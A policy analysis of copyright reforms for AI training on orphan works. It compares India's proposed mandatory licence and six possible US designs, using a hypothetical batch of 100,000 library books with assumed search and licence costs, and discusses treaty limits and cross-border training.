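India's proposal would do the most for developers who want to use orphan works. In December 2025 a government committee recommended a mandatory licence that would let developers train on copyrighted works in return for royalties set under the law, according to LiveLaw's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works*. Owners could not opt out. LexisNexis' *DPIIT committee on AI and copyright suggests compromise position on data mining* (2025) explains that a non-profit body would collect royalties for both members and non-members. The licence would therefore cover orphan works automatically, but collecting royalties for non-members would not help anyone find them. Developers would pay only after putting their AI systems on the market.

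The plan is not law and has stalled. Intepat's *AI Training and Copyright in India* reports that Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's trade body, dissented within the committee and wanted an exception with an opt-out. The committee had promised a second paper by February 2026. In October, Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported that the committee had not yet prepared it.

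The Delhi High Court has taken a different view from the committee in the news agency ANI's case against OpenAI. According to Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, the court held that developing language models would become uneconomic if training required licences from many sources. The order is interim, as Hindustan Times' *No news content for AI-training without licences* (2026) notes, and the court has yet to decide the case.

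### The batch

Suppose a company has access to 100,000 American library books, all on paper, in copyright and published before 2000. It wants to scan them and train a commercial model. Assume that the courts have rejected fair use for this kind of training, and that Congress then adopts one of six reforms:

- a limitation on remedies, like the one in the 2008 Senate bill
- a public licence for each title, like the British one
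- an extended collective licence
- a compulsory licence
- a mining exception with an opt-out
- a registration duty, under which anyone may use an older book unless its owner registers it

The books have three kinds of owner. Active owners manage their rights and answer letters. Inactive owners do neither, but a diligent search would find them. Missing owners are those whom a diligent search would not find, so their books are orphan works. Every figure in this table is an assumption:

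| | Active | Inactive | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 20,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Owners who leave an extended licence | 50% | 5% | 0% |
| Owners who opt out of an exception | 80% | 5% | 0% |
| Owners who register | 90% | 20% | 1% |
| Owners who collect money due to them | 100% | 50% | 1% |

The share of missing owners is close to the 43% that Barbara Stratton found among British books that were or might have been in copyright. The other figures are guesses. Owners removed only about 2.5% of the books from Norway's online bookshelf, but more would probably refuse AI training, so the table implies that 12% would leave an extended licence. More of the active owners opt out of the exception than of the licence because the exception pays them nothing.

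The costs are assumptions too. A search costs $100, and checking a title against a register or a list of opt-outs costs $1. Under every design that requires payment, permission to train costs $60 a book, roughly what the Norwegian library pays per title over ten years. The company can identify the active owners from trade databases at no cost. The figures leave out buying and scanning the books, legal fees, and the cost of running a collecting society or a register.

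### Results

| Reform | Books usable | Cost to the company | Paid to owners | Main risk left over | May the company share the scans? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limitation on remedies | 40% | $8.0 million | $24,000 | An injunction, or a court finding a search inadequate | Only with users who make their own searches |
| Public licence per title | 40% | $10.5 million | $24,000 | The licences expire | No |
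| Extended collective licence | 88% | $5.3 million | $1.8 million | Owners leave after training | With other licensees, if the society agrees |
| Compulsory licence | 100% | $6.0 million | $2.4 million | A treaty dispute | With other licensees, if the law allows it |
| Exception with opt-out | 82% | $0.1 million | Nothing | The company misses an opt-out | No |
| Registration duty | 74% | $0.1 million | Nothing | The company misses a registration | Yes, if the law frees every use |

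Under the limitation on remedies, the company spends $8 million searching for the owners of the 80,000 books without an active owner, and it can use the 40,000 books whose owners it cannot find. If 1% of these owners later appear, it pays 400 people $60 each. The public licence requires the same searches, plus $2.4 million in licence fees and about $140,000 in application fees at British rates.

Under either design, the company could also ask the owners it found for a direct licence. If 40% of them agreed, it could use another 24,000 books, bringing the total to 64% of the batch. These licences would cost $1.4 million at $60 each, but $120 million at the $5,000 each that HarperCollins obtained.

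The sharing column shows what each design permits. Mining exceptions generally don't let a company publish its copies. The UK Government notes that compilers of datasets often get round this by supplying links to works already online, but links don't help with a book that exists only on paper. The registration duty is the only design here that could let a library publish its scans for anyone to use.

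All six reforms would open at least 99% of the orphan works to the company. They differ much more in how they treat the 60,000 books whose owners can be found and in how much the company spends on searches and fees.

### Which assumptions change the ranking

Fair use matters most, because if American courts accept it for training, the company can buy and scan the books without any of these reforms and would have little reason to pay for a collective licence. Reform would then matter mainly for sharing scans and for developers in countries without fair use.

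The next most important assumption is the licence price. With a limitation on remedies, the company makes two searches for every orphan work it can use, so each usable work costs $200 plus 1% of the licence price. With an extended licence, each book costs the full licence price. The two designs cost the same per usable book at a licence price of about $202, and the limitation on remedies is cheaper above that. At $5,000 a book, the extended licence would cost $440 million and the limitation on remedies $10 million, though the limitation would still make fewer than half as many books usable.

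Lower search costs would also change the order. If software could do a search that a court would accept for less than about $30, the limitation on remedies would be cheaper per usable book than the extended licence, even at a price of $60. The software would have to find the right heirs in wills and local records, as well as search databases more quickly.

Under the reforms that require a search, the cost per usable book depends heavily on the share of owners who are missing. Suppose only 10,000 of the books are orphans and 70,000 have inactive owners. The company still has to make 80,000 searches, so each usable book costs about $800. The extended licence would cover almost as many books as before, 86,500 instead of 88,000.

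The share of books usable under the exception with an opt-out depends on who opts out. Publishers might reserve their whole backlists, including books whose rights they returned long ago. If they reserved half the books with inactive owners and a quarter of the orphans, the usable share would fall from 82% to 54%, well below the share under the registration duty.

A flat fee also suits large companies better than small ones. The U.S. Copyright Office suggests that small developers may prefer to pay a percentage of their revenue or profits. At a hypothetical royalty of 1% of revenue, a start-up earning $2 million a year would pay $20,000 a year instead of paying $6 million for the compulsory licence before it had a product.

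Under the original assumptions, the extended licence looks best for anyone who wants most of the books used, owners paid and refusals respected. The limitation on remedies is better for anyone who thinks reform should affect only orphan works. Congress could adopt the limitation fairly quickly, whereas an extended licence would need a collecting society with far more American authors and publishers than any has now.

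### Taking books from owners who can be found

Authors and publishers may suspect that AI companies talk about orphan works to get the rest of the library, and the batch gives them some reason to. The compulsory licence would let the company use 60,000 books without asking their owners, even though those owners could be found. The exception would do the same for 42,000 such books, and the registration duty for 34,000. The extended licence would do so for 38,000, if all the active owners who stay in it have joined the society. The two reforms that require a search would not let the company use any of these books without asking, as long as the searches were honest and competent.

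Supporters of the broader reforms can reply that a search for each title costs more than most old books would earn, and that most inactive owners would lose nothing. This is a fair argument for covering books that nobody sells, but not for including a novel that is still in print, and a law could easily exclude such books. If the extended licence left out all 20,000 books with active owners, the company could still use 78,000, including every orphan.

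The Authors Guild made a similar distinction in its comments to the U.S. Copyright Office. It proposed an extended licence for future training on works that people do not usually sell or license. Under its proposal, only organisations equipped to reach professional writers would represent them. The Copyright Alliance said it would not oppose an extended licence if an industry, such as book publishing, generally agreed to it and the law applied only to that industry. There may therefore be room for a compromise on old books, though the Spanish government withdrew its proposal for an extended licence for AI training.

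The opposite mistake is to require a licence in all cases, as most respondents to the British consultation wanted. This protects active owners, but it closes orphan works to anyone who cannot afford a search and an application for each book. The owners of orphan works gain almost nothing, because they cannot sell licences until somebody finds them.

### Collecting fees for people who never receive them

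In the batch, the extended licence raises $5.3 million, but about $3.5 million of it never reaches the owners for whom the society collected it. The public licence does worse, with missing owners collecting $24,000 of the $2.4 million in licence fees. The investment firm a16z raised this problem with the U.S. Copyright Office, arguing that a compulsory licence could not get royalties to the right people because nobody can identify the owners of much of the text used in training. It was thinking mainly of websites. Most books name an author and a publisher, which gives a society a better chance of finding the owner, but the names in the batch's orphan works don't lead to an owner who can be found.

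One argument for charging anyway is that free orphan works would compete with books by living authors. If a developer could choose between a free local history from 1955 and a similar one by a living historian for $60, it might leave out the newer book. Charging for both would remove that incentive. This is a reasonable argument for a small fee, but it doesn't justify giving the missing owner's share to other authors.

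It would be better to charge for most orphan works only when an owner appears. Even if 10% of the missing owners in the batch came forward, they would be due $240,000, a tenth of what the public licence collects for all of them. Developers could pay that amount into a fund and promise to top it up if more owners claimed. The fund would protect heirs who appeared after a developer had gone bankrupt. Developers would save about $2.2 million on the batch.

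### Treaty limits on formalities and exceptions

The Berne Convention's ban on formalities protects only foreign works, so Congress could apply a registration duty to this batch of American books. If 30% of the books were foreign, with the same mix of owners as the rest, the duty would let the company use only about 51,500 books instead of 73,600.

A milder version would avoid most of this problem. Owners who did not register would keep their copyright but could recover only the ordinary licence fee. US law already limits statutory damages in a similar way, even for foreign owners. At the claim rates assumed above, the company would pay unregistered owners about $1.1 million. Foreign governments might still object, but a rule that limits damages is easier to defend than one that removes the right to payment.

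Exceptions face a different limit, which the UK Government calls the "three-step test". An exception must apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and must not unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate interests. In 2000 a World Trade Organization panel applied the test to a US law that let many bars, restaurants and shops play broadcast music without paying. It found that the main exemption failed, partly because most bars and restaurants qualified. The British Copyright Council cites this case to argue that both of the government's proposed mining exceptions would fail every step.

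The Council has a stronger case against an exception for all books than against one for orphan works. A broad exception would cover books that publishers already license for training, so it could well conflict with the normal exploitation of those books. An exception limited to books whose owners could not be found after a diligent search is a much more special case, and nobody is exploiting those books. If it also pays owners who later come forward, it probably meets the third step. The compulsory licence pays owners, which helps with the third step, but payment does not make the licence a special case.

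Extended licences are harder to classify. Their supporters see them as a way of managing rights, not as an exception to copyright, because the price is negotiated and owners can opt out. This argument is less convincing for missing owners, who cannot opt out. The licence would be easier to defend if the legislature also limited it to books no longer on sale.

These limits matter less to an individual heir than they might seem to, because only governments can bring disputes to the World Trade Organization. After losing the case about music, the United States paid compensation for a few years and left the law unchanged. But a country that wants others to protect its films and software has good reason to avoid a dispute over old books.

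### Different laws in different countries

An extended licence adopted by Congress would not cover copies made abroad, so a company that moved its scans to Canada would need permission or an exception there too. Governments could make this much simpler by recognising each other's orphan works decisions, as EU countries do under the 2012 directive, but none of the four proposals for AI training suggests doing so.

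The UK Government points out that companies can choose where to train. If Britain kept requiring a licence for each orphan work while American courts allowed training for free, a large developer would train in the United States. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, an English court held that an imported model was not an infringing copy, because it did not contain the works used to train it. Getty has appealed. If the ruling stands, people in Britain could use a model trained abroad on British orphan works, but a British company could not train the same model at home without thousands of licences. Small companies have less money for lawyers and foreign data centres, so the licence requirement would mostly restrict British start-ups and do little for missing owners.

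The European Parliament wants to prevent this by applying EU copyright law to any model sold in the EU, wherever the company trained it. Under the EU's current exception, most orphan works would still be available for training, and the rule would mainly protect owners who have opted out.
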